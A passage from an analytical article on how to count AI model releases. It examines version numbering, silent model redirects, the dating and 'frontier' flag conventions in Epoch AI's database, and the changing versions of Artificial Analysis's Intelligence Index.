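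The same sequence looks much slower if only whole-number versions count. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 392 days after GPT-5. OpenAI still appears to have sped up, but this count leaves out o1 and o3, the reasoning models it released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 under separate numbering.

OpenAI's numbers don't measure a fixed amount of progress either. According to 9to5Mac, OpenAI promised warmer, more natural answers with GPT-5.1 and meant GPT-5.3 Instant to fix ChatGPT's "cringe" tone. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking 28 days after the GPT-5.3 coding model but two days after GPT-5.3 Instant, the chat model, so the gap between 5.3 and 5.4 depends on which model counts as the start of 5.3. Models with the same number can also differ widely in ability. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6 on the ECI, 15 points below GPT-5.5.

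The Chinese developer DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models, Pro and the smaller Flash, in April 2026. On 31 July it replaced the Flash preview with what Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026) called the official version. DeepSeek added only a date to the name, making it V4-Flash-0731. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that the model had the same structure and size as the preview but DeepSeek had retrained it. An updated Pro model, V4 Pro 0813, followed on 13 August.

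By version number, DeepSeek released one model in those four months, but according to Epoch AI, V4 Pro 0813 scored 5.9 points above the April version, a larger gain than any single step in the GPT-5 series. Counting version numbers would credit OpenAI with six new releases for the 11 points it gained after GPT-5, and DeepSeek with none for its 5.9 points. Counting model names doesn't help much, because it gives DeepSeek two releases in April and none for the retrained models.

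Counting snapshots gives DeepSeek four releases, which is fairer. But each company still decides which changes get a separate snapshot, so this rule depends on how much a company discloses and, like any rule that relies on names, treats these companies differently.

What counts as a release affects ordinary claims about competition. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) said in September that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. Epoch AI's list for 28 May to 31 July has four Anthropic models, each released on a different day, and three OpenAI models, all released on 9 July. OpenAI was one release behind Anthropic if every model counts, but three behind if models from the same family released on the same day count as one. The 56 days from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 equal OpenAI's median gap between versions since GPT-5, so it had not slowed down by its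 own version numbers.

### Changes that no release list captures

A model can also change while its full technical name stays the same. When Google released the May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it said the name gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 would automatically point to the new model. A program that requested the March version by its exact date would then get the May version, which may have been weaker.

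Google had disclosed the change only in a sentence under the new model's entry, and some developers missed the notice or objected to the change. One wrote on Google's developer forum, in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, that a request for the 03-25 model had returned a response labelled 05-06. Another reported in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025) that the redirect had worked shortly after the release but was no longer in place on 7 May. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* said that the old model was still available through Vertex, Google's cloud service. If these individual users' reports are right, the same dated name referred to different models on different days and in different Google services.

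Google has since done this with finished models too. According to Google, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 8 October 2026, 56 days after releasing 3.7. A table of events can include these redirects because Google publishes their dates, but a table of models would normally leave them out because they don't add a new model.

DeepSeek similarly replaced the April preview of V4 Flash in its API. On 31 July, it began serving the retrained model under the existing API name, and it published the model's weights later that day (Agentpedia, 2026). DeepSeek's own app and website did not change (TechNode), so the app and the API were running different models from that date.

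Changes that a developer doesn't announce when it makes them are the hardest to record. In January 2026, OpenAI mistakenly lowered the "Extended" setting of GPT-5.2 Thinking without releasing a new model or changing a name. Outsiders can date that change because OpenAI later recorded it in its release notes. If a developer never records a change, outsiders can at best ask the model the same questions every day and look for a shift in its answers. This gives at most an approximate date and may not reveal what changed, so any count of updates is a minimum.

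### Should point releases count?

The main reason to leave out point releases is that a company can create as many as it likes, so a count that includes them could rise just because a company changed its marketing. A new version number also doesn't guarantee a better model. GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, and Gemini 3.6 Flash slightly lower than Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both differences are well within the margin of error, so these updates probably changed general ability little.

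But leaving them out would have hidden some of the largest gains of 2026. The table compares three updates from that year with several full versions, using scores from Epoch AI.

| Update | Type | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro to V4 Pro 0813 | dated update, 2026 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | point release, 2026 | 5.0 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.1 | point release, 2026 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June) to Gemini 3 Pro | full version, 2025 | 7.2 |
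| o3 to GPT-5 | full version, 2025 | 2.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 to V4-Pro | full version, 2026 | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 to GLM-5 | full version, 2026 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | full version, 2025 | 0.5 |

DeepSeek gained about twice as much from its dated update to V4-Pro as it had from moving to V4. In GLM, a model series from the Chinese company Z.ai, the point release also gained about twice as much as the full version before it. For all three updates from 2026 at the top of the table, the 90% intervals of the old and new scores don't overlap, so noise is unlikely to explain the gains.

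These are some of the best cases, and many point releases gained much less. Claude Opus 4.7 gained about one point and GPT-5.4 gained 0.3. Small gains can add up, though. Between Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic's Opus models gained 18.6 points, and 14.7 of those came from point releases 4.1 to 4.8. A list with only full versions would show the whole gain as a single jump after 14 months.

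V4-Flash-0731 supports the same conclusion, though less directly, because Epoch AI has no score for the April preview. According to DeepSeek's own figures, reproduced by the model-hosting company SiliconFlow, the Flash model rose from 61.8 to 82.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a test of long programming tasks. The preview of the larger Pro model had scored 12.8 on DeepSWE. A developer's own comparison deserves some suspicion, but *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent tests also placed the new Flash above the Pro preview. Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, treated the updated Flash as a release in its own right, and Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* (2026) lists it as a separate model.

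A new whole version number is still some evidence of a large advance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 99% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% two months earlier. Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark, compared with Sol's 83%. Gemini 3 Pro was a large advance too. But Claude Sonnet 4 was only a slight improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a compiler can't assume that a full version is a large advance or that a point release is a small one.

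It is better to include every known snapshot in the data and apply a rule afterwards. To measure how active companies are, it makes sense to count the days on which each company released at least one model. A family of models released on the same day then counts once, and no type of update is excluded. To measure progress, a gain rule is better, provided it measures each gain from the last version counted. Neither count uses version numbers, so a company can't raise either by renaming its updates.

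The gain rule has its own drawbacks. A compiler can apply it only to models that have scores, and it misses improvements in price. GPT-5.6 Terra did about as well as GPT-5.5 at half the price, which matters a great deal to anyone paying for millions of requests, but it is not an advance on a scale that measures only capability.

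## Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI's database of AI models goes back to 1950 and had 3,731 entries in late November 2026. Epoch AI calls it the largest public database of its kind. It began as the data for a report on how the computation used to train models had grown, and its main purpose is still to study long-run trends. One finding is that training computation has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010.

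A one-month error in one model's date barely changes a trend line fitted to fifteen years of models. But two releases may be only a few weeks apart, so the same error can reverse their order or make releases look clustered when they were not.

### How models get in, and how late

Epoch AI includes a model in the database if it is reliably documented, learns from data, and has actually been trained. For example, it leaves out one historically important work on neural learning because the work was purely theoretical. Epoch AI runs an automated search for new models every week, and staff add others they find in news coverage, company announcements and benchmark results. It tries to add the most prominent releases within days and expects to have major models within two weeks, but less prominent ones can take months.

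Our World in Data republishes some of this data and logs what changes between downloads. Its *data-diff* (2026) compares copies from 19 and 30 August 2026. The later copy had three new models: MiniMax-M3, dated 1 June; LongCat-2.0, dated 29 June; and a Qwen model dated 8 August. A count of June releases from the earlier copy would therefore have missed at least two. Our World in Data's copy has only about 1,050 models, so it is probably the "notable" subset, and the missing models may already have been in the full table without that label.

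One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (the 13 August update), also disappeared between the two copies. The log doesn't include a reason for the removal.

Epoch AI adds some models to the database well after their release, which can make it look as if releases have slowed. *CPSC 573 Final Project* (Malik, 2026), a University of Calgary student audit of the database, counted 520 models from 2023, 946 from 2024 and 538 from 2025. The 43% drop in 2025 is probably due in large part to the date of Malik's copy, March 2026, by which time Epoch AI had had much less time to find models from 2025 than from 2024. A fairer comparison would set the 2025 models in a March 2026 copy against the 2024 models in a March 2025 copy, but someone would need to have kept the older copy, because Epoch AI updates the download file every day.

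The files also need cleaning before anyone counts rows. Malik removed 15 duplicate entries from the file of all models. The smaller files of notable or large models also contained 83 models that did not appear under the same names in the file of all models.

### One date field with several meanings

Epoch AI's main database gives each model a single date, which can be its publication, announcement or release date. Epoch AI doesn't say which of these takes priority, and the date field doesn't show which one was used. Two models launched in the same way could therefore have dates from different stages of the launch.

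Some of the dates are approximate. If Epoch AI knows the year and month but not the day, it enters the 15th. If it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. Epoch AI's earlier manual for the same data, the *Epoch Database Guide*, has the same convention. The convention works well enough for trends because the middle of the period is a sensible guess.

Dating a model to the 15th when sources give only the month can create false clusters. Suppose four companies released models on 3, 11, 19 and 27 June 2019, and the surviving sources give only the month. All four models would get the date 15 June, so someone looking for clusters would find four releases on one day, although they were actually eight days apart.

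Filled-in dates can also make releases look more regularly spaced than they were. If the sources give only the month of release for two models, one in May and the other in June, the recorded gap is 31 days, but the real gap could have been anything from 1 to 60 days.

No column marks the filled-in dates, but a reader can estimate how many there are. In a large table, about as many models should fall on the 15th as on the 14th or the 16th. If the neighbouring days have 100 models each and the 15th has 160, about 60 of the dates on the 15th are probably filled in. The same comparison works for 1 July and the days around it. Neither comparison can identify which dates were filled in.

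To find them, a compiler can first select every suspicious row. In Python's pandas library, with the date split into columns, that takes one line:

`suspect = df[(df.day == 15) | ((df.month == 7) & (df.day == 1))]`

The next step is to look up each of these models through the source link in its row. If there are too many to check, the compiler can run the analysis with and without them and see whether the result changes. Simply deleting them all is risky because some of the dates are real. For example, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 on 15 October 2025, and deleting a real release joins the gaps on either side of it into one longer gap. For monthly counts, the compiler can keep the models dated the 15th, since the month is right either way, and check only those dated 1 July.

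Filler dates are probably a minor problem for recent, well-known models. Epoch AI's table of capability scores has about 225 models dated up to 2 August 2026. Only four are dated the 15th of a month, compared with about seven expected by chance alone, and none is dated 1 July. Filler dates are more likely among older and more obscure models.

### Two date columns in the capability data

Epoch AI publishes its capability scores in separate tables, called exports here, and one of them has two date columns. "Version release date" is when the tested version was released. "Publication date" appears to come from the model's row in the main database. The two dates can be far apart, as these examples from Epoch AI show.

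| Version | Version release date | Publication date | Publication date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus (April 2025) | 28 Apr 2025 | 6 Feb 2024 | 447 days earlier |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 20 Nov 2024 | 13 May 2024 | 191 days earlier |
| Grok-2 (December 2024) | 12 Dec 2024 | 13 Aug 2024 | 121 days earlier |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 Jan 2026 | 2 Feb 2026 | 6 days later |
| Mistral 7B (first version) | 27 Sep 2023 | 10 Oct 2023 | 13 days later |
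| DeepSeek LLM 67B | 29 Nov 2023 | 5 Jan 2024 | 37 days later |

GPT-4o is a single model in the main database, so its May, August and November versions all have the publication date 13 May 2024. Sorting by that column places the two later versions in May instead of on the days OpenAI released them.

Epoch AI does not handle every update this way. Google released new previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in May 2025. The Pro preview has its own publication date, 6 May, while the Flash preview has the date of the first Flash version, 17 April. This is probably because Epoch AI treats the Pro preview as a separate model and the Flash preview as a version of an existing one. Whether an update counts as a new model therefore affects its date as well as the number of rows.

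In the last three rows of the table, the publication date is later than the release date. Epoch AI most likely used the date of the technical paper, which developers of downloadable models often publish after the weights. The difference for Kimi K2.5 is only six days, but it moves the release from January to February, which changes any monthly count.

The version release date is the better column for counting releases. For o3, it gives the date of the release rather than the announcement. But this column also contains errors.

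### Four dates that look wrong

Another capability export has only one date for each model, labelled "Release date". Epoch AI uses this table to estimate that the best score rises by 14 points a year. At least four of the table's dates look wrong or doubtful when compared with the more detailed export.

| Model | Date in the single-date table | Other dates from Epoch AI | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
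| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 4 Mar 2024 | date in the technical name |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) | 25 Jan 2024 | 6 Nov 2023 | date of a later snapshot |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025) | 31 Mar 2025 | 25 Mar 2025 | date given for the paid preview |
| Grok-3 mini | 24 Jun 2025 | 19 Feb and 9 Apr 2025 | unclear |

Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku on 4 March 2024, and Epoch AI's database lists that as the publication date for all three. But it lists 29 February as the release date for Opus and Sonnet, and 7 March for Haiku. These release dates seem to come from the models' technical names, such as the one for Opus, which ends in 20240229. As a result, the database has two release dates, a week apart, for models that were announced together.

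The dates in Anthropic's technical names for its models are generally a poor source of release dates. They are earlier than the release by 5 days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 8 days for Claude Opus 4 and 23 days for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI has the actual release dates for these later models.

Epoch AI groups two snapshots under the name "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)", one from 6 November 2023 and the other from 25 January 2024. The table that lists one date per model uses the later date, which makes the model's release appear 80 days later than it was.

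The 31 March date for Gemini 2.5 Pro matches neither of Google's releases. It comes from the paid preview's row in the detailed export, which gives the correct date, 25 March, for the free version. Using 31 March in a list of ECI records shortens Gemini 2.5 Pro's time in the lead from 22 days to 16, because o3 passed it on 16 April.

Grok-3 mini has three dates spread over 125 days. The middle date, 9 April 2025, is also the API date for Grok 3, so it is probably when programmers could first use a beta of the smaller model. The June date may belong to a later version. The April date is best recorded as second-hand until someone finds xAI's own announcement.

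No simple correction fixes all of these. The single-date table gives the date of the later version for GPT-4 Turbo and the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but for the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro it gives the preview date, 5 June, instead of the stable release date, 17 June. It is safer to compare the tables and look up every model whose dates differ.

The errors have little effect on Epoch AI's own estimate. At 14 points a year, a six-day error equals about 0.2 points, far less than the uncertainty in any score.

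### What makes a model "notable"

Epoch AI recommends its notable models for data analysis. In late November 2026, 1,128 of the 3,731 models had at least one recorded reason for being notable. Epoch AI accepts any of these:

- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
- a very high number of citations
- a high training cost
- more than a million monthly users
- historical significance
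- a staff judgement that the model is as notable as the others

A benchmark counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, ten submissions from three or more research groups, or a paper at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. The benchmark can be in any field, so a model that sets a record in biology or weather forecasting can be notable without competing with GPT-5 or Claude. The list therefore covers much more than frontier models in the usual sense. It also omits some frontier models. Malik found 137 models in Epoch AI's frontier file, 14 of which were missing from the notable file.

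Epoch AI has published two citation thresholds. Its page on inclusion criteria lists more than 5,000 citations, while its main page still gave 1,000 in November 2026, the same number as in the earlier manual. It is unclear which threshold staff apply. The difference could affect many academic models from the 2010s, but it hardly matters for recent commercial models, which usually qualify through their benchmark results, cost or number of users.

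A model meets the cost criterion if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 prices or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever threshold is higher. The highest cost in Malik's copy was about $388 million, so the working threshold in March 2026 was about $3.9 million. Epoch AI has a cost estimate for only 6% of models, so this criterion can rarely be applied directly.

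A model can become notable long after its release. Epoch AI updates citation counts every month, so a paper from 2022 may pass the citation threshold in 2026, which raises the number of notable models from 2022. Totals for the same year can therefore differ between copies of the database made at different times.

When a developer releases several sizes of a model, or several checkpoints from one training run, Epoch AI prefers to list the version trained with the most computation. It adds others only if they are notable in their own right. The earlier manual had a related "Exclude" field, which staff used to keep the smaller members of a family out of statistical analyses. This makes sense for studying trends, because a family of six similar models would otherwise count six times as much as a single model.

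When counting releases, the preference removes most of the false gaps of zero days that appear when several models in a family come out on the same day. But it can leave out a cheaper model that matters to customers, and a later update may get no row if it used no more computation than the original. A count of notable models is closer to a count of important projects than to a count of launches.

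### How the frontier flag works

Epoch AI also marks some models as "frontier", using the compute rule. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take every model with an estimate of its training computation.
2. Put the models in order of release date.
3. When a new model appears, rank it by computation against all the models released so far.
4. Flag it if it is in the top N, and keep the flag even if larger models push it down later.

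The example below applies this to ten real models, using Epoch AI's estimates of their training computation. The ranks are among these ten only, so they are higher than in the full database.

| Model | Published | Training operations (× 10²⁴) | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 21 | 1 |
| Mistral Large | Feb 2024 | 11 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 27 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 38 | 1 |
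| Grok-2 | Aug 2024 | 30 | 2 |
| Grok 3 | 17 Feb 2025 | 350 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 33 | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | 380 | 1 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 500 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 66 | 4 |

Six of the ten models are flagged with N = 1, eight with N = 2, nine with N = 3, and all ten with N = 4. Raising N adds few models because computation grew so quickly that most new models entered at or near the top. N would matter much more if computation had stayed flat.

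GPT-5 has the lowest rank in the table, although it set an ECI record on the day of its release. Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is probably within a factor of 3 of the true value, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so if the other nine figures are right, its true rank could be anywhere from first to tenth.

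Epoch AI's own estimates for the same model can also differ. The table uses 380 for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives 64 in its list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. With the lower figure, GPT-4.5 would rank second and GPT-5 third, so N = 3 would be enough to include all ten models.

### Did the rule change from top ten to top five?

In September 2025, Epoch AI defined frontier models on its main page as the top ten, and it still did so on 28 July 2026. By 8 October 2026, it had changed this to the top five, which is also the definition in its field guide.

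The number of models flagged as frontier barely changed. Malik found 137 in March 2026, when the published rule was top ten, and Epoch AI had 138 in late November, when the rule was top five.

That is hard to reconcile with a real change of rule. Every model in the top five is also in the top ten, so applying the narrower rule to the whole table would add no flags and would remove the flag from each model that had entered in sixth to tenth place. New models released since March could have offset some of those losses, but they are very unlikely to have left the total one higher.

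Epoch AI had most likely been using the top five for some time and then corrected the description. It could also have kept the old flags and applied the new rule only to new models. Its changelog has a May 2025 entry about clarifying the frontier criterion, but the entry doesn't give the old or new wording. A researcher could settle the question by recalculating the ranks and checking whether any flagged model entered below fifth place. Anyone who publishes a count should do that anyway and state the N they used.

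### When developers stop disclosing computation

Epoch AI can't rank a model without a compute estimate, so the model can't get a flag. In November 2026, Epoch AI had estimates for 1,429 models, or 38% of the database, down from 43% in March. Over those eight months, the database grew by 494 models, but the number with a compute estimate grew by only 50. Some estimates will come later, since Epoch AI often adds a model before estimating its compute. But the models without estimates include the ones that matter most for a list of frontier releases.

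Seven models set an ECI record between October 2025 and June 2026, from GPT-5 Pro to Claude Fable 5. None of them had a compute estimate in a mid-2026 copy of the capability data. Most models with an estimate had downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5, and their developers publish more about training. The number of flagged models rose by only one between March and November 2026, even though several frontier models launched in July.

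Missing estimates can also change which other models get flagged. Suppose xAI had given too little information for anyone to estimate the computation used to train Grok 3 and Grok 4. With N = 2, the example would still have eight flagged models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 would replace the two Grok models, and readers couldn't tell from the total that any models were missing.

When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may estimate a language model's computation from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating computation to score, using models whose computation is known. It then finds the computation that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch AI tested the method on models with known figures, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

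When the method estimates a model's computation from its scores, the compute rule largely ranks that model by capability. Some flags would then rest on a different kind of evidence from others, and the column does not distinguish them. Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, because they use extra computation while answering and the usual relationship between computation and scores may not hold. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is least useful for the models whose compute figures are most often missing.

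*Data Dictionary*, the documentation for an outside project that uses Epoch AI's data, compares Epoch AI's flag with three alternatives. One is a fixed threshold. Another selects the largest model from each company in each calendar year. In the example above, this would also select eight models, leaving out Grok 3 and GPT-5. The weakness of this rule is that a model can lose its flag later in the year. Grok 3 was xAI's largest model of 2025 until Grok 4 came out in July, so the list for a year isn't final until the year ends.

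The third alternative ranks each model only against those released in the previous twelve months. This keeps very large older models from excluding new ones, but it works badly once the largest developers stop disclosing compute. Their last models with known compute leave the comparison after a year, and the threshold falls to the level of the remaining models. In April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 one day before DeepSeek released V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 had no compute estimate, so no compute rule could include it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had one, and only a handful of models from the previous year had higher figures. It would therefore probably count as a frontier model under the twelve-month rule, although it scored 9.4 points lower than GPT-5.5 on the ECI.

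## Artificial Analysis and its Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis tests models itself, so it can rank a model even if the developer discloses nothing about training. That makes its data useful for recent leading models that Epoch AI can't rank under its compute rule. Its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, also compares the price and speed of models and of the companies that host them. In its review of 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) advertised subscriptions from $3,000 a quarter and invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises", so some of the companies it ranks are probably also its customers.

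People who count releases use Artificial Analysis's dates to list models and its scores to decide which ones are frontier. The firm does not seem to have published a definition of the dates, and the scores change when it changes its tests.

### What each entry records

Anyone with a free key can download the list of models through the firm's API. The sample entry in Artificial Analysis's API reference is for Z.ai's GLM-5.3:

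| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| id | cd684ea4-… | permanent identifier |
| name | GLM-5.3 (Max) | display name |
| slug | glm-5-3 | short name for web addresses |
| release_date | 2026-08-18 | the only date |
| trusted_access | false | true for a restricted security model |
| Intelligence Index | 32 | score on version 5 |

In older documentation, Artificial Analysis recommended matching records by identifier, because names and slugs can change. If someone matches two downloads by name, a renamed model will look as if one model disappeared and another came out.

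Artificial Analysis makes a separate entry for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. On 3 September 2026, it added GPT-6 Astra without reasoning and GPT-6 Astra at low effort as two evaluations with separate pages. lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), a copy of the ranking from 31 May, lists GPT-5.5 second, third and sixth at three effort levels, and its first ten rows contain only seven models.

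Someone counting releases has to merge these rows. The effort level is usually in brackets at the end of the name, so this line of Python removes it:

`df['model'] = df['name'].str.replace(r' \([^)]*\)$', '', regex=True)`

But the firm also puts snapshot dates in brackets, as in "GPT-4o (Aug '24)", so the line would merge that snapshot with the other versions of GPT-4o. Removing only brackets that contain an effort level, such as "low" or "max", is safer.

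The `trusted_access` field marks security models that have fewer safeguards and that developers offer only to approved users. Only paying customers receive this field, so a free user could mistake a restricted model for a public release. The field also has no date, so it can't show when a model's access changed.

### A release date without a definition

Artificial Analysis describes `release_date` only as "ISO date string" (year-month-day). Its API guide repeats the format, and its methodology page covers tests and scores. Artificial Analysis does not seem to define the event that the date records, so the cadence figures that the investment firm ARK derives from the data are uncertain too.

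The dates in the firm's articles give some indirect evidence of how it dates releases, because three of them can be compared with developers' own posts. Artificial Analysis dates Claude Fable 5's lead from 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. It places GPT-5.6 within two days of 8 July, which fits OpenAI's general release on 9 July but not the June preview. Its date for Kimi K3, 16 July, fits Moonshot's launch post but not the later release of the weights.

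All three models became available to the public and in the API on the same day, so they can't show which date the firm prefers. GPT-5 Pro would be a better test, since OpenAI released it in ChatGPT 60 days before adding it to the API. The articles might also follow a different convention from the `release_date` field.

### How the index combines its tests

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results on a scale from 0 to 100. Version 5 has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. The API reference includes GLM-5.3's result on every test, so a reader can recalculate the model's score.

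| Test | Subject | Weight | GLM-5.3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | long office projects | 15% | 50.2% | 7.5 |
| AutomationBench-AA | business workflows | 5% | 62.2% | 3.1 |
| GDP.pdf | long professional documents | 5% | 11.2% | 0.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real software projects | 15% | 21.6% | 3.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | command-line work | 10% | 40.9% | 4.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific computing | 15% | 9.5% | 1.4 |
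| CritPt v2, hard subset | research physics | 10% | 33.5% | 3.4 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual knowledge | 10% | 32.3% | 3.2 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | avoiding wrong guesses | 5% | 61.1% | 3.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | expert exam questions | 10% | 17.9% | 1.8 |

The total is 31.4, but the published score is 32. The difference probably comes from the first row, AA-Briefcase. Its results are Elo ratings, calculated from head-to-head comparisons, which the firm converts to percentages by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. The firm fixes the rating used in the index when it adds a model, but the rating on the model's page can change later. If the fixed rating were at least 16 points above the current 1504, the total would round up to 32.

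The effort level can matter more than the choice of model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, it gave Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model, a score of 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. The lower score was only three points above that of GLM-5.3 at maximum effort. A count based on scores should use each model's best setting, or at least the same setting throughout.

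### The same score on different versions

Artificial Analysis numbers versions of its index the way software developers do. A change from 4 to 5 is a major revision, 4.1 to 4.2 is a minor one, and 4.1 to 4.1.1 is a patch, or small correction. The firm advises comparing scores within the same major version.

Version 4.1 of June 2026 gave the most weight to office tasks, command-line work and customer service in banking. Version 4.3 of September replaced the banking test with one on business automation and introduced harder command-line tasks. Version 5 added tests of scientific computing and real software projects. Between June and October, the firm removed or revised every test in version 4.1. Tests unchanged from version 4.3 make up only 35% of the weight in version 5.

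The index changed partly because models had come close to the maximum score on some tests, and partly because developers can train models on public questions. The share of the index based on private questions or answers rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. Both are good reasons to change a test, but the changes mean that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

| Model | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
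|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 59 | 47 | – |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 44 | – |
| GLM-5.3 | – | – | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 53 | 57 |

A fixed correction can't convert scores from one version of the index to another, because updates change different models' scores by different amounts. From version 4.0 to 4.1, GPT-5.5's score fell 5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell 11. In the move to version 5, GLM-5.3's score fell 12 points and GPT-6 Astra's rose 4. The advice to compare scores within a major version also seems too loose, because Kimi K3's score fell 13 points between versions 4.1 and 4.3. It is better to compare scores only within the same minor version.

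Comparing scores from different versions of the index can be misleading. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is probably better than its predecessor, GLM-5.2, even though it scored 32 on version 5 and GLM-5.2 scored 51 on version 4.1. GLM-5.2 was six points behind Kimi K3 in July, whereas Artificial Analysis scored both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 at 44 on version 4.3. If the new tests affected both companies' models about equally, GLM-5.3 was roughly six points better than GLM-5.2.

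A fixed line at 50 therefore selects a different group of companies each time the index changes:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Top score | Companies above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | 50 | 0 |
| around 1 June | 4.0 | 61 | at least 9 |
| early June, rescored | 4.1 | 56 | 2 |
| 17 July | 4.1 | 60 | 6 |
| 7 September | 4.3 | 53 | 2 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | 58 | 2 |

The January figure comes from a report by the news site The Decoder on the launch of version 4.0, which also gives the top score on version 3 as 73. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) reproduces the 7 June ranking, with eight companies above 50, and lmlearning.cn's copy adds a ninth, Moonshot. On 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.1. Among the models available in early June, only those from Anthropic and OpenAI still scored above 50, and the other seven companies dropped out although their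 models had not changed.

Patches have smaller effects but are harder to detect, because the API reports only the first two parts of the version number. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grading models in August, most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. Someone comparing downloads from before and after the patch would see version 4.1 in both and might conclude that Meta had improved the model.

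Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote on 4 September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable through recent major launches. It introduced version 4.2 that day and version 4.3 three days later. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the firm had scored the model on three versions of the index within five days of the model's launch.

### Did version 5 include older models?

A historical series can continue across versions of the index if Artificial Analysis retests older models. It retested at least the leading models when it introduced version 4.1, and the August patch replaced all published scores.

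Version 5 seems to have covered far fewer models at first. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of language-model designs, checked the gallery's models on 2 November, six days after the launch. Only 15 of the 87 with a page at Artificial Analysis had a version 5 score. The gallery isn't a random sample, and the firm may have added scores since. But in early November, nobody could have used version 5 to plot progress over several years.

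Some of the scores Artificial Analysis publishes are estimates, which it shows on a model's page until it has run its own tests. The free API has no field that marks these estimates, so anyone compiling a dataset has to check each model's page to avoid mixing them with measured scores.

The practical solution is to save a dated copy of the ranking under each version. The newsletter datamager had to recover old rankings from the Internet Archive because the firm no longer displays them. The newsletter then linked four periods of the index using known models as fixed points, with OpenAI's o1 set at 1200. On that scale, GPT-4 Turbo is at 530 and the current frontier is at 1900.

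### The eight days in July

On 17 July, Artificial Analysis reported that four companies had launched frontier models in eight days:

| Company | Launch | Date | Score on version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July | 54 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | by 10 July | 59, 55 and 51 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | by 10 July | 51 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 16 July | 57 |

Artificial Analysis counted GPT-5.6 as one launch, although it tested three models. Six companies now had a model scoring above 50 (these four, Anthropic and Z.ai), up from two in early June. Claude Fable 5 stayed in first place with 60, but its lead shrank from four points to one.

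The number of launches and the number of companies both depend on where the firm drew its line. Two of the six companies, Meta and Z.ai, were at 51, so raising the line by a single point would have removed them. At 55, most of the apparent change disappears:

| | Above 50 | At least 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Launches in the eight days | 4 | 2 |
| Models launched | 6 | 3 |
| Companies in early June | 2 | 2 |
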